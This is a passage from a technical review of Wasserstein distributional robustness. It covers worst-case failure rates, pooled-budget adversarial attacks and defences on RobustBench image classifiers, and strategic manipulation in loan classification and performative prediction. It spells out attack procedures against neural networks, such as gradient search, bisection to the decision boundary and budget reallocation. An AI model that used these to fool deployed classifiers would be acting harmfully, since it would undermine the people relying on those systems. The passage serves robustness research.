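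A smaller radius restores a low bound. The system that fails at 5 keeps its worst-case rate at one in a million up to a radius of 0.25 under W-infinity, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ under W2 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ under W1. However, when risk is measured as the average loss over the worst share β of cases, the right rate of shrinkage depends on β and on the shape of the tail, which is itself in doubt (Deo, 2025, *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*).

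Deo instead estimates the tail from less extreme data, extrapolates it, and considers only distributions close to the result under a strict divergence. In tests on simulated data, Danish fire losses and stock returns, this gave much lower worst-case losses than Wasserstein balls, without understating the risk. But this set excludes heavier tails by design, so it offers no protection against someone who deliberately creates extreme inputs.

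The low W-infinity figure may also be unreliable. A test of one million inputs would contain 0.29 failures on average, too few to measure the reference rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. That rate is instead calculated by assuming normality, and any error in it carries over to the W-infinity bound. If the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, the failure rate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, nearly six times the W-infinity bound. That distribution is 0.1 from the reference under W2 and 0.08 under W1, so both finite-order balls contain it. Under W-infinity it is infinitely far away, because stretching a normal distribution moves values in its tails by arbitrarily large distances.

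*Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) gives a related argument for using Wasserstein balls when failure states are too rare to estimate accurately. The set of distributions should contain the true one with high confidence, or at least some that give the rare events a probability above zero. A W-infinity ball of radius ε meets even the weaker condition only if some reference input lies within ε of a failure state.

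The threat can also be that a small share of inputs moves far. Suppose an attacker controls one input in 100,000 and moves each one by 5, from a typical value to the edge of the failure region. The failure rate rises to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, or 36 times the reference rate. A W-infinity ball of radius 0.1 does not include this attack.

The smallest radii that include the attack are at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ under W1, 0.016 under W2 and 5 under W-infinity. At these radii, the worst-case failure rate is 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ under W1, 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ under W2 and 50 per cent under W-infinity. The W1 bound is about five times the rate the attack produces, which is close enough to be useful. The earlier W1 figure was 3.6 per cent because a W1 radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move 2 per cent of all inputs by 5. An engineer who chooses that radius has already assumed a failure rate of at least 2 per cent, so the objection applies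 to radii chosen without a particular attack in mind.

Even a recorded attack can give a misleading radius. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee warn in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* that adversarial outliers can greatly distort a measured Wasserstein distance. If the same attacker sent inputs of 5,000 instead of 5, the failure rate would not change, but the W1 distance would be a thousand times as large, and a ball of that radius would have a worst-case failure rate of about 2 per cent. To bound the failure rate without this distortion, the engineer can count each movement only up to the edge of the failure region.

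## Image classifiers attacked under all three orders

Computing a worst-case failure rate requires the distance from each input to the failure region. For a neural network that classifies images, this distance is usually too hard to compute exactly. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) instead search for nearby failures and use them to attack 18 image classifiers under W1, W2 and W-infinity.

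The 18 classifiers come from RobustBench, a public repository of networks, most of them trained to resist attacks on individual images. Ten sort the small colour images of CIFAR-10 into 10 classes, four sort those of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes, and four classify the larger photographs of ImageNet. The reference distribution gives equal weight to each test image, with 10,000 images for each CIFAR set and 5,000 for ImageNet.

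The ground cost between two images is the largest change in any colour value of any pixel, and it is infinite if the correct label changes. With colour values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1, the radius under all three orders is 8/255 for the CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

### From nearby failures to an attack

The first stage searches for a misclassified image close to each correctly classified one. It selects the three to ten highest-scoring incorrect labels, with the number depending on the data set. For each of these labels, it changes the image in steps of a quarter of the radius, always in the direction that raises that label's score fastest relative to the correct label's.

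The search along each path stops at the first misclassified image or after 16 steps. If it finds a failure, it halves the gap between the last correct image and the first misclassified one eight times. This locates the edge of the failure region along that path to within about a thousandth of the radius. The search keeps the closest failure from all the paths.

The second stage is a linear programme that divides each test image's probability among a short list of candidate destinations, including its original position. It maximizes the share of probability on misclassified images while keeping the mean of distance^p at or below ε^p. If every image has just one misclassified candidate, applying the greedy rule to the distances found gives the solution. Under W-infinity, the programme discards every candidate further than ε and treats each image separately.

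Because the second stage accepts candidates from any source, Le and colleagues can also give it the results of five existing attacks, including AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks on individual images. The table shows the lowest accuracy of a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, under any of the six searches on each data set.

| Data set | Unattacked | W-infinity | W2 | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
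| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the failure rate rises from 15.4 per cent without an attack to 44.5 per cent under W-infinity, 74.8 per cent under W2 and 87.1 per cent under W1.

These pooled attacks move many images a short distance each. The W1 attack on CIFAR-10 makes a further 71.7 per cent of the images fail, with a mean change over all images of at most 8/255. The images it moves therefore change by at most 11.2/255 on average. For W2, the same calculation gives a root-mean-square change of at most 10.4/255. Many images evidently need a change only slightly larger than 8/255 to fail, and the attacker can make it with budget left over from images that need less or already fail. In the rare-failure example, by contrast, the W1 adversary moved a few inputs by 28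 times the radius on average.

One of the ten CIFAR-10 classifiers had only ordinary training, with no defence against attack. It classifies 94.78 per cent of the unattacked images correctly and none of them under attack, whichever order limits the attacker.

The order can change which of two defended networks looks more robust. On CIFAR-10, a network that Xu and colleagues trained in 2023 has an accuracy of 65.8 per cent under W-infinity, against 70.8 per cent for a larger network by Wang and colleagues from the same year. The Xu network is more accurate under W2 (40.8 against 38.3 per cent) and W1 (27.7 against 24.9 per cent). Accuracy under W-infinity depends only on how many images lie within 8/255 of failure. The Xu network has more of these, but its other images probably lie further from failure than the Wang network's, so attacking them uses more of a pooled budget.

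### What an attack leaves unknown

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate, because it produces one distribution inside the ball and another distribution in the same ball may cause more failures. The nearest failure a search finds may be further away than the true nearest failure, so the attack may overestimate how much budget an image requires. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, except for the two zeros, which are exact.

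This uncertainty is larger under the finite orders. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the six searches give accuracies between 55.5 and 62.3 per cent under W-infinity, but between 25.2 and 40.6 per cent under W2. Under W-infinity, the distance to a failure doesn't matter as long as it is within ε, but under W1 or W2, any unnecessary distance takes up budget that the attacker could have used on another image.

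Le and colleagues test this by adding the halving step to four existing attacks. The step lowers mean accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points under W1 and W2, but by at most 2 points under W-infinity. AutoAttack gives the lowest accuracy on all three ResNet-18 models under W-infinity, but on none of them under W1 or W2. An attack that is strong on individual images is therefore not necessarily a good starting point for a pooled attack.

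Their own search also cannot find a failure further away than 32/255 on the CIFAR sets, because its sixteen steps of a quarter radius cover at most four times the radius. This may explain why it leaves an accuracy of 2.03 per cent on CIFAR-100 under W1, where another search reduces accuracy to zero. A pooled budget permits changes beyond that range, so the true W1 and W2 accuracies of the stronger networks may be lower than those reported.

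### The first distributional attack

The benchmark improves on an attack that Bai and colleagues introduced in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023). Researchers had already modeled attackers with Wasserstein balls and trained networks against that model, but according to Bai and colleagues, they still tested the networks with attacks that limited each image separately. The 2023 attack uses a budget pooled across images. Bai and colleagues describe the order p as an index of "image-wise flexibility".

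The attack is based on an approximation for small radii. For a smooth loss, the highest average loss within radius ε is roughly the ordinary average loss plus ε times a slope, Υ. Under W2 with the largest pixel change as ground cost, Υ is the root mean square, over all images, of each image's sum of absolute pixel gradients. The attack changes every pixel of an image by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's gradient. This amount is proportional to the image's sum divided by Υ, so images whose loss rises steeply receive larger changes.

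After each step, the attack scales the changes down if they exceed the shared budget. Under W-infinity, every image receives a step of the same size, and the method becomes projected gradient descent, a standard attack on individual images.

The choice of loss was decisive. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps rising as a network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attack that maximizes it uses budget on images the network already misclassifies. Bai and colleagues replaced it with a loss that stays constant once an image is misclassified, so that the remaining budget goes to images the network still classifies correctly.

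They compared these losses on leading RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. AutoAttack, which limits the change to each image as W-infinity does, reduced average accuracy to 57.66 per cent. With cross-entropy, the W2 attack reduced it only to 61.32 per cent, although every distribution allowed under W-infinity is also allowed under W2. With the new loss, the W2 attack reduced it to 45.46 per cent. A weak result for a pooled attack can therefore reflect shortcomings in the attack, and is poor evidence that a network is robust.

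Bai and colleagues also estimate a lower limit on accuracy from average losses and the slope Υ. This takes less than two seconds for 100 images, whereas AutoAttack takes 3 to 40 minutes, depending on the network. The estimate is valid only for small radii. For attacks of 8/255 on individual images, it exceeded the measured accuracy of some networks, so it is not a guaranteed limit.

In *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026) have since developed an attack under a W1 budget. They also argue that attacks on individual images may waste perturbation.

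### Why redistribution helps only under a pooled budget

The 2023 attack produces one altered version of each image and moves all of the original's probability to it. Le and colleagues call this the direct version and compare it at order 2 with their linear programme, which takes its candidates from the same attack. Switching from the direct version to the linear programme lowers accuracy from 46.71 to 31.42 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 14.52 to 8.14 per cent on CIFAR-100, and from 15.26 to 8.29 per cent on ImageNet.

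The direct version wastes budget because it sets how far to move each image before it is clear which images will fail. Some images change a lot but the network still classifies them correctly, and others end up well past the edge of the failure region. In the ten-input example, moving every input by 1 likewise uses the whole W2 budget but makes only one input fail.

The linear programme puts the images that did not fail back in their original positions, where they use none of the budget. The halving step moves the failed images back to the edge. Together these changes free enough budget to make more images fail.

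Splitting an image's probability between destinations adds at most 0.01 percentage points on a test set of 10,000, so it explains hardly any of the gain. Some of the gain comes from a wider search, because the linear programme also receives candidates that the attack found at four times the radius, which the direct version does not.

Under W-infinity, the largest difference between the two versions is 0.06 percentage points. The limit ε applies to each image separately, so a difference can arise only when the direct version misses an image's worst candidate within ε.

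### Training with a substitute for the failure rate

Defenders face a related problem in training. They train a network through small adjustments that reduce its loss, but a small adjustment usually leaves the number of failures unchanged, so they minimize a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. Le and colleagues prove that this substitute can rank two classifiers in the wrong order, even if defenders could compute the worst case over the ball exactly.

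With two labels, one classifier can have a lower average cross-entropy than another and still fail more often. Classifier A gives the correct label a probability of 50.05 per cent on every image, so it is always right, and its cross-entropy is 0.692. Classifier B gives the correct label 49.95 per cent on 99 images in 100, which it gets wrong, and 100 per cent on the last one. Its average cross-entropy is 0.687, although it fails on 99 per cent of the images. If small changes to the images do not alter these probabilities, B still has the lower cross-entropy and the higher failure rate under attack.

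For every order and any positive radius, Le and colleagues construct cases with two classifiers, where the one with the lower worst-case cross-entropy has a worst-case failure rate close to 100 per cent and the other never fails. The only losses that always rank classifiers correctly by worst-case failure rate are positive multiples of the failure count, with or without a fixed amount added for each label.

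Such disagreements also occur in practice, though perhaps not often. Le and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the ordinary test set. Under all three orders, one of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18.

### Defences against a pooled budget

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*, by the same researchers as the 2023 attack, adapts TRADES, a common defence. TRADES trains a network to classify unaltered images correctly and to give similar predictions for altered versions. The new method replaces the limit on how much each image can be altered with a W2 limit on the alterations to all the images together.

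Training with a shared budget takes a lot of computation, because the right change to one image depends on every other image in the training set, and one would have to repeat the whole calculation each time the network is updated. The researchers avoid this by estimating Υ from a random tenth of the training images and giving each batch of 512 images its own budget, which is larger for batches whose losses rise more steeply.

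They applied this method for at most 20 further passes through the training data to five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted attacks on individual images. The table shows the networks' accuracy afterwards at a radius of 8/255, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Images used in the earlier training | Under W2 | Under W-infinity | Unattacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019 network) | 50.53% (+7.54) | 59.99% (+2.95) | 83.71% (−1.21) |
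| CIFAR-10 only (2024 network) | 53.42% (+9.66) | 62.12% (+1.98) | 85.44% (−1.10) |
| External images added | 52.14% (+1.15) | 63.39% (−3.05) | 85.93% (−3.55) |
| 20 million synthetic images added (Cui and colleagues) | 58.02% (+4.86) | 68.71% (−2.21) | 88.88% (−3.28) |
| 20 million synthetic images added (Wang and colleagues) | 55.93% (+3.79) | 69.19% (−1.43) | 91.45% (−0.99) |

Every network improved under W2. The two previously trained only on CIFAR-10 images also improved under W-infinity, but the three previously trained with extra images lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points. The researchers link this loss to the further training, which used only the original CIFAR-10 images. They suggest that training from scratch against both kinds of attack might avoid the loss, but would take much more computation.

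The W2 gains are less certain than they look, because the researchers measured them with the direct version of their own attack. Le and colleagues attacked Wang and colleagues' network as it was before the additional training. The direct attack left it with 52.3 per cent accuracy, while Le and colleagues' own method left it with 34.7 per cent. That difference of almost 18 points is more than four times the gain from the additional training. The networks were also trained against the same type of attack later used to test them, so part of the improvement may not carry over to a better attack.

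A more recent defence, from *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026), replaces the fixed radius with a penalty. The adversary can choose any distribution, but the defence subtracts from the adversary's gain λ times the squared W2 distance between that distribution and the original one. This λ has the same role as the multiplier in the duality theorem. A given λ may correspond to some radius, but the defender does not know which one in advance, and that radius changes as the network learns.

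With a fixed penalty λ, the adversary can treat each image separately, maximizing the loss minus λ times the squared distance moved. For a neural network, the usual step-by-step search often stops at a destination that is only locally optimal. Swapping the destinations of two images can then reduce the total squared distance. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that no swap can reduce this total under an optimal attack, and they propose two ways to remove such swaps. One pools the destinations found for a whole batch and gives each image the best of them. The other trains a second network to choose the movements, with a structure that rules out such swaps.

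Both methods were tested on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, which could move each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. The second method was 57.71 per cent accurate and the first 54.47 per cent, compared with 50.26 per cent for training against attacks on individual images. Both methods were also about 1.4 points more accurate on unattacked images and about 3 points more accurate on images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, but they took five to six times as long to train.

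A defence built around W2 therefore improved robustness to changes of individual images. The better search, rather than the pooled budget, appears to account for most of the gain. With the same penalty but the ordinary search, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 48.86 per cent, slightly worse than after training on individual images. The tests limit the change to each image separately, so they do not measure how the networks would perform against an attacker with a W2 budget.

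### Visible change and limited effort

RobustBench uses a radius of 8/255 for attacks on individual images, and the W1 and W2 experiments use the same radius. Whether the lower accuracies under W1 and W2 describe a real threat depends on what stops an attacker from changing an image further.

The most common reason given for limiting the size of an alteration is that people would notice a larger one. *BlackboxBench* (2023) compares attacks by adversaries who cannot see inside the network. One attack succeeds on 27 per cent of images with a limit of 1/255 and on all of them with a limit of 32/255, but as the limit rises, the alterations contain more and more obvious features of the class that the attacker wants the network to predict. *Adversarial Training* (2019) also notes that larger changes are easier for both people and detection programs to spot.

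A limit of this kind applies to each image separately. If a reviewer would notice a change of 12/255 to one image, the attacker cannot compensate by leaving another image untouched. W-infinity is therefore the better model here. If 8/255 is the largest change that escapes notice, the relevant accuracy for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 is 55.54 per cent. The W1 and W2 attacks reach lower accuracies partly by making changes that the reviewer would notice.

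The largest change to a pixel is a crude measure of visibility. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many colour values considerably, though a viewer would hardly notice. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) instead measure how far brightness has to move within the image, so small shifts and rotations count as small changes. This changes the ground cost but not the order, because the limit still applies to each image separately.

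The argument from visible change is weaker when detection is a matter of chance. Suppose an attacker submits 10,000 images and can tolerate reviewers catching 100 of them on average. If the chance of detection is proportional to the size of the change and reaches 1 per cent at 8/255, the attacker can make any changes that average no more than 8/255, which is a W1 budget. If the chance grows with the square of the change, the same reasoning gives a W2 budget. An attacker who cannot risk a single detection has to keep every change below the size anyone might notice, which is again a limit per image.

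Money and effort are easier to pool across images than pixel distance. An attacker who pays for computing time can spend less on the images that fail quickly and more on the difficult ones. But the budget must then be measured in money, and pixel distance can be a misleading substitute. Some attacks in *BlackboxBench* start from an image that the network already misclassifies and gradually bring it closer to the original. The longer such an attack runs, the smaller the final change becomes, so a small change costs more than a large one. A pooled limit on pixel distance would treat the small change as cheaper. A better ground cost is the price of making each image fail, used with order 1 because prices add up.

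Many attackers probably face both limits. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack adds about 2,900 errors to those the ResNet-18 already makes, with no change above 8/255. Suppose these 2,900 images all take the same effort to attack, and the attacker knows which they are but can attack only 1,000. The failure rate then rises from 15.4 to 25.4 per cent, well below the W-infinity figure of 44.5 per cent.

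## Applicants who change their features to pass a threshold

Loan and university applicants also have a reason to alter the inputs a classifier receives. Unlike an attacker with 10,000 images, each applicant spends money or effort on one change and gains from one decision. Researchers call the study of this behaviour strategic classification.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game in which a decision maker publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and each applicant then decides whether to change their features, at a cost. In the paper's example, a school uses the number of books in a family's home to predict success, so parents fill the attic with cheap books that nobody reads.

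Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection is worth −1, so an applicant who goes from rejection to acceptance gains 2. Applicants whom the rule already accepts change nothing. Any other applicant finds the lowest-cost change to their features that leads to acceptance, and makes it only if its cost is less than 2.

If passing is worth 2 to an applicant and each unit of distance costs c, no applicant moves further than 2/c. Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024) derive this limit for linear classifiers under several measures of distance in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*. In general the limit, written B below, is the gain divided by the cost per unit, and it acts as a per-input budget.

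Real costs may not be proportional to distance. For instance, buying books costs money, but giving them away is free. Hardt and colleagues find efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs are one-sided in this way, and prove that the task is computationally intractable for some ordinary distances. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that their one-sided costs seem unrealistic, because moving between any two sets of features is always free in at least one direction. With a single feature and a threshold, only upward moves matter, so the plain distance is enough.

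### A threshold at 0.7

Suppose a bank judges applicants by one feature, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and accepts everyone at 0.7 or above. An applicant gains 2 from being accepted, and raising the feature costs 20 per unit, so applicants will raise it by at most B = 0.1. Those who start between 0.6 and 0.7 raise their feature to exactly 0.7, so 10 per cent of all applicants cross the threshold.

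Each acceptance of an applicant who does not qualify counts as a failure. An applicant who starts at x below 0.7 has a distance to failure of 0.7 − x, and one who starts at 0.7 or above cannot fail. The ground cost is the size of the change in the feature. It is infinite for any change in an applicant's identity or true qualification, as it was for a change in an image's label.

Counting every crossing as a failure assumes that applicants change their features without changing their true qualifications. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects*, assume instead that changing a feature can also change the true qualification, as when an applicant uses savings to pay off a debt. Under that assumption, some crossings reflect real improvements, so 10 per cent overstates the failure rate.

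The applicants who cross the threshold make up a tenth of the population, and the distances they move are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The mean movement over the whole population is therefore 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the mean squared movement is 0.1 × 0.01/3. For a radius ε, the cut-off distance u satisfies u²/2 = ε under W1 and u³/3 = ε² under W2.

| | W1 | W2 | W-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
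| Radius measured from this shift | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| Worst-case failure rate at that radius | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Worst-case failure rate at radius 0.1 | 44.7% | 31.1% | 10% |

The predictions for the three orders differ by a factor of more than four when all three use the same radius, but they are identical and correct when each order's radius is measured from the shift itself.

### Why the calibrated predictions agree

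The applicants follow the same cut-off rule as the worst-case adversary, with B in place of the cut-off distance u. When u equals B, the same people move to the same places.

No plan that fits within a smaller radius can produce as many failures, so the radius measured from the applicants' movements is exact at every order. It is just large enough for the adversary to repeat what the applicants did. The argument holds for any population in which everyone has the same B and moves only as far as necessary, whether or not the features are evenly spread.

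Applicants with separate budgets behave like an adversary with a pooled one because they all face the same cost per unit of distance, which corresponds to the multiplier λ in the duality theorem. Under W1, the adversary moves an input only if λ times its distance to failure is below 1. An applicant here moves only if 20 times the distance is below 2, or equivalently, if 10 times the distance is below 1. So λ is 10, the cost per unit divided by the gain, and the cut-off distance is its reciprocal, 0.1.

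The theorem's formula gives the same result, 10 per cent. With λ = 10, the budget contributes 10 × 0.005 = 5 per cent and the adversary's mean net gain adds another 5 per cent. Under W2, λ multiplies the squared distance, so λ is 100, but the cut-off distance is still 0.1.

The agreement holds only for the threshold at which the bank measured the shift. Suppose the bank raises the threshold to 0.8 but still regards anyone who starts at 0.7 or above as qualified. Applicants between 0.7 and 0.8 raise their feature to 0.8, and nobody who starts below 0.7 can reach it. The failure rate is zero, which matches the worst case for the W-infinity ball of radius 0.1. The W1 ball of radius 0.005 allows a failure rate of 4.1 per cent and the W2 ball of radius 0.018 allows 2.6 per cent, because an adversary with a pooled budget can move a few applicants further than 0.1.

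For applicants with equal budgets, then, the per-input budget is the quantity that still applies under a new rule. The new rule's drawback is that one applicant in ten is qualified but now has to change their features to be accepted. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, describe the same burden and say that nobody has yet found an adequate remedy.

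### Unequal budgets

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, doubt that all applicants share one cost function. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* extends the original model to applicants who value acceptance differently.

Suppose most applicants have a budget of 0.1, but a small share have a budget of 0.5 because money or need makes them more willing to change their features. With the threshold at 0.7, everyone in this small group who starts at 0.2 or above can cross it. The table compares the true failure rate with the worst case under each order, using radii measured from the applicants' movements.

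| Share with budget 0.5 | True failure rate | W1 | W2 | W-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 50% |
| 1% | 10.4% | 11.1% | 13.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 14% | 18.4% | 23.8% | 50% |

A single rich applicant who moves from 0.2 to 0.7 raises the W-infinity radius to 0.5. The ball then allows every other applicant to move just as far, and the predicted failure rate rises to 50 per cent. W1 gives the prediction closest to the true rate because a long movement adds to the distance only in proportion to its length.

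This comparison treats applicants as distinct people. If the ground cost ignored identity, a chain of short moves could replace each long one, as in the bookshelf example. With 1 per cent of applicants in the rich group, the W-infinity distance would be 0.104, and the worst-case failure rate in the ball of that radius would equal the true rate of 10.4 per cent. A bank that compares only the overall distribution of features before and after the shift would measure this smaller radius.

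But the smaller radius understates how far the rich applicants can move. If the bank raised the threshold to 0.85, the worst-case failure rate over the W-infinity ball of radius 0.104 would be zero, although 0.35 per cent of all applicants could still cross the threshold without being qualified.

### Imitation and misjudged effort

Applicants may not know the threshold, and may copy someone who has already passed. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who must end up within a set distance of an accepted peer they can see. An applicant's best move then depends on where those peers are, so it can't be predicted from the applicant's own features and the decision rule alone.

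Suppose the only visible peer is at 0.75 and applicants with a budget of 0.1 copy that person exactly. Only those who start between 0.65 and 0.7 move, and the failure rate is 5 per cent. If we measure the radii from their movements, the worst-case failure rate is 8.7 per cent under W1, 9.6 per cent under W2 and 10 per cent under W-infinity. All three overestimate the failure rate because each applicant moves 0.05 further than needed for acceptance, and the adversary uses that extra distance to make others fail.

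Measuring each movement only as far as the threshold brings all three predictions back to 5 per cent. The result still depends on where the visible peer is, though. If the peer were at 0.8, no unqualified applicant would move, and at 0.7, 10 per cent would cross the threshold.

Applicants can also misjudge what a change is worth. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) model this in *Beyond Rational Illusion* using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. In their model, applicants overestimate small chances of acceptance, judge outcomes against personal reference points, and feel losses more strongly than gains.

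A bias that all applicants share does not by itself make the three orders' predictions differ. If all applicants weigh costs twice as heavily as a rational applicant would, B falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and all three calibrated predictions are 5 per cent. The predictions differ when applicants have personal reference points, because these give them unequal budgets.

Bias also makes defences unreliable. Lv and colleagues use "over-defence" to mean guarding against manipulation that never happens. If the bank raises its threshold to 0.8 and the qualified applicants between 0.7 and 0.8 give up instead of manipulating, the bank wrongly rejects 10 per cent of all applicants. The opposite error, under-defence, occurs when applicants change their features more than a rational applicant would and so get past a rule the bank designed for smaller changes.

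User studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) provide some direct evidence that people respond to algorithms in biased ways. In the paper's theory, people misperceive how much weight a classifier gives each feature, so they put too much effort into some features and too little into others. This can leave the firm better or worse off than if applicants were fully rational.

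Even a rational applicant may try and fail. Chen, Tang and colleagues let the chance of success fall steadily from 1 at the threshold to 0 at distance B. In the example, half of the applicants who try then succeed, so the failure rate is 5 per cent. A few succeed from almost 0.1 away, so the successful applicants are not just the nearest 5 per cent. If they stop at the threshold, the calibrated worst case is 5.8 per cent under W1, 6.3 per cent under W2 and 10 per cent under W-infinity.

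### Boundaries that applicants cannot easily search

The same cut-off rule applies when the boundary between acceptance and rejection is curved. Applicants move if the nearest accepted point is within B. A formula gives that point for a linear classifier, but for a neural network an applicant has to search for it.

Geary and colleagues compare two ways of searching. The first follows the slope of the network's score minus the cost of movement. The second looks for the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance, with the cost kept below 2, and uses a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. Both discard any change that does not lead to acceptance or whose cost is too high.

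On a public credit data set, the slope search found worthwhile changes for 26.6 per cent of the points and the constrained search for 79.8 per cent. Both searches ran against the same convex network, which was trained without regard to manipulation. Because of the final check, both figures are lower bounds on the share of points that could cross the threshold.

The gain and the cost were the same in both searches, so B did not change. A pooled radius measured while applicants search badly would be too small once they, or a firm that advises them, learned to search well. The limit of B would still hold, because it depends only on the gain and the cost.

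Training against the stronger search helped only a little. For a standard neural network, it raised accuracy under that search from 50.0 to 54.3 per cent, but lowered accuracy on unaltered data from 73.6 to 62.5 per cent. A later paper, *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, 2026), describes a training method that accounts for how each change to the classifier alters the applicants' response, and reports better accuracy under manipulation on common data sets.

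Manipulation also changes the shape of the effective boundary. The set of applicants who end up accepted includes everyone within B of the published boundary, just as the enlarged failure region includes every input within u of failure. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) tests this on random polynomial classifiers. The effective boundary is about as complex as the original when applicants can move only a little, but as they move further it develops sharp corners and needs a higher-degree polynomial to describe it.

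### Limiting the response of the whole population

Each of these departures requires a new model of the individual applicant. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, avoid this by making an assumption about the population instead. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when the decision maker uses a rule with parameters θ, and assume that

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ s × ‖θ − θ′‖

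for any two rules. The number s is called the sensitivity. If s is zero, the rule has no effect on the data. Strategic classification is a special case of this framework, but the response may have any cause, such as a high interest rate that makes a borrower more likely to default.

Perdomo and colleagues use the assumption to study retraining, in which the decision maker repeatedly fits a new rule to the data the last one produced. They consider losses whose slope changes at a rate of at most β and whose curvature in θ is at least γ. Each round multiplies the distance between any two rules by at most sβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable rule, the best rule for the data it produces.

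A limit on W1 is enough for this proof because, as Drusvyatskiy and Xiao explain, the slope of the average loss changes by at most β times the W1 distance between two distributions. A count of failures does not have this property, since it jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so the theorem does not apply directly to the failure rate.

In the standard example, each applicant's benefit is proportional to their score, minus a penalty proportional to the square of the distance they move. Everyone then moves by the same amount in the same direction, including applicants who would be accepted without moving and those who would be rejected anyway. The feature distributions under any two scoring rules therefore differ by a uniform shift, so the W1, W2 and W-infinity distances between them are equal.

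When the bank's threshold rises slightly above 0.7, applicants who start just above 0.6 stop manipulating their feature, which falls back by almost 0.1. Most of the others who manipulate raise theirs just enough to meet the new threshold. The table gives the distance between the populations before and after the rise.

| Rise in the threshold | W1 | W2 | W-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0019 | 0.010 | 0.1 |
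| 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

For this population of applicants, who either move or give up, the W1 distance is never more than 0.2 times the rise, so the sensitivity is 0.2. Under W2 and W-infinity, the ratio of the distance to the rise grows without limit as the rise shrinks, so no finite sensitivity exists. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that one could measure the response in other ways.

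The order-1 distance works here because it limits average movement, so it permits large individual responses as long as few people make them. If the threshold rises by 0.01, a sensitivity of 0.2 allows an average movement of 0.002. All applicants could move by 0.002, or 2 per cent could move by 0.1, or 0.4 per cent could move by 0.5.

A bank can turn the bound into a worst-case failure rate by using the data it collected under the old threshold as the reference distribution. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) similarly builds a Wasserstein ball around the data collected after each deployment, so the centre changes with the rule. The paper proves that retraining against the worst case in the ball can still converge.

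In the example, 10 per cent of applicants are unqualified and are already at 0.7. If the threshold rises to 0.71, an adversary with a W1 radius of 0.002 can move all of them across it using half its budget. The other half is enough to move another 0.9 per cent, who start just below 0.6. The worst-case failure rate is 10.9 per cent, compared with a true rate of 9 per cent.

Even the W1 assumption fails if many applicants respond at the same threshold. Suppose a tenth of them start at 0.605. They all give up when the threshold passes 0.705, and the average feature falls by about 0.01, however small the rise in the threshold. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) traces discontinuities to the standard model of the rational applicant and proposes assuming directly that the population's response varies smoothly with the rule. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*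 (2023) changes the sensitivity assumption in another way and proves convergence for some non-convex losses.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common wherever decisions depend on a threshold. They cite public schools in Wisconsin, where graduation rates jump at a cut-off in pupils' predicted chance of graduating. Schools often use such cut-offs to decide who gets extra help.

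They also repeat a small example in which no stable rule exists. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They solve this by choosing at random among the rules that a learning algorithm produces over time. If the algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single rule in hindsight, the random mixture becomes stable, however the population responds. But stability only means that no other rule would do better on the data the mixture produces, and that data may still include many applicants who crossed the threshold by manipulating their features.

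## Search against a language model

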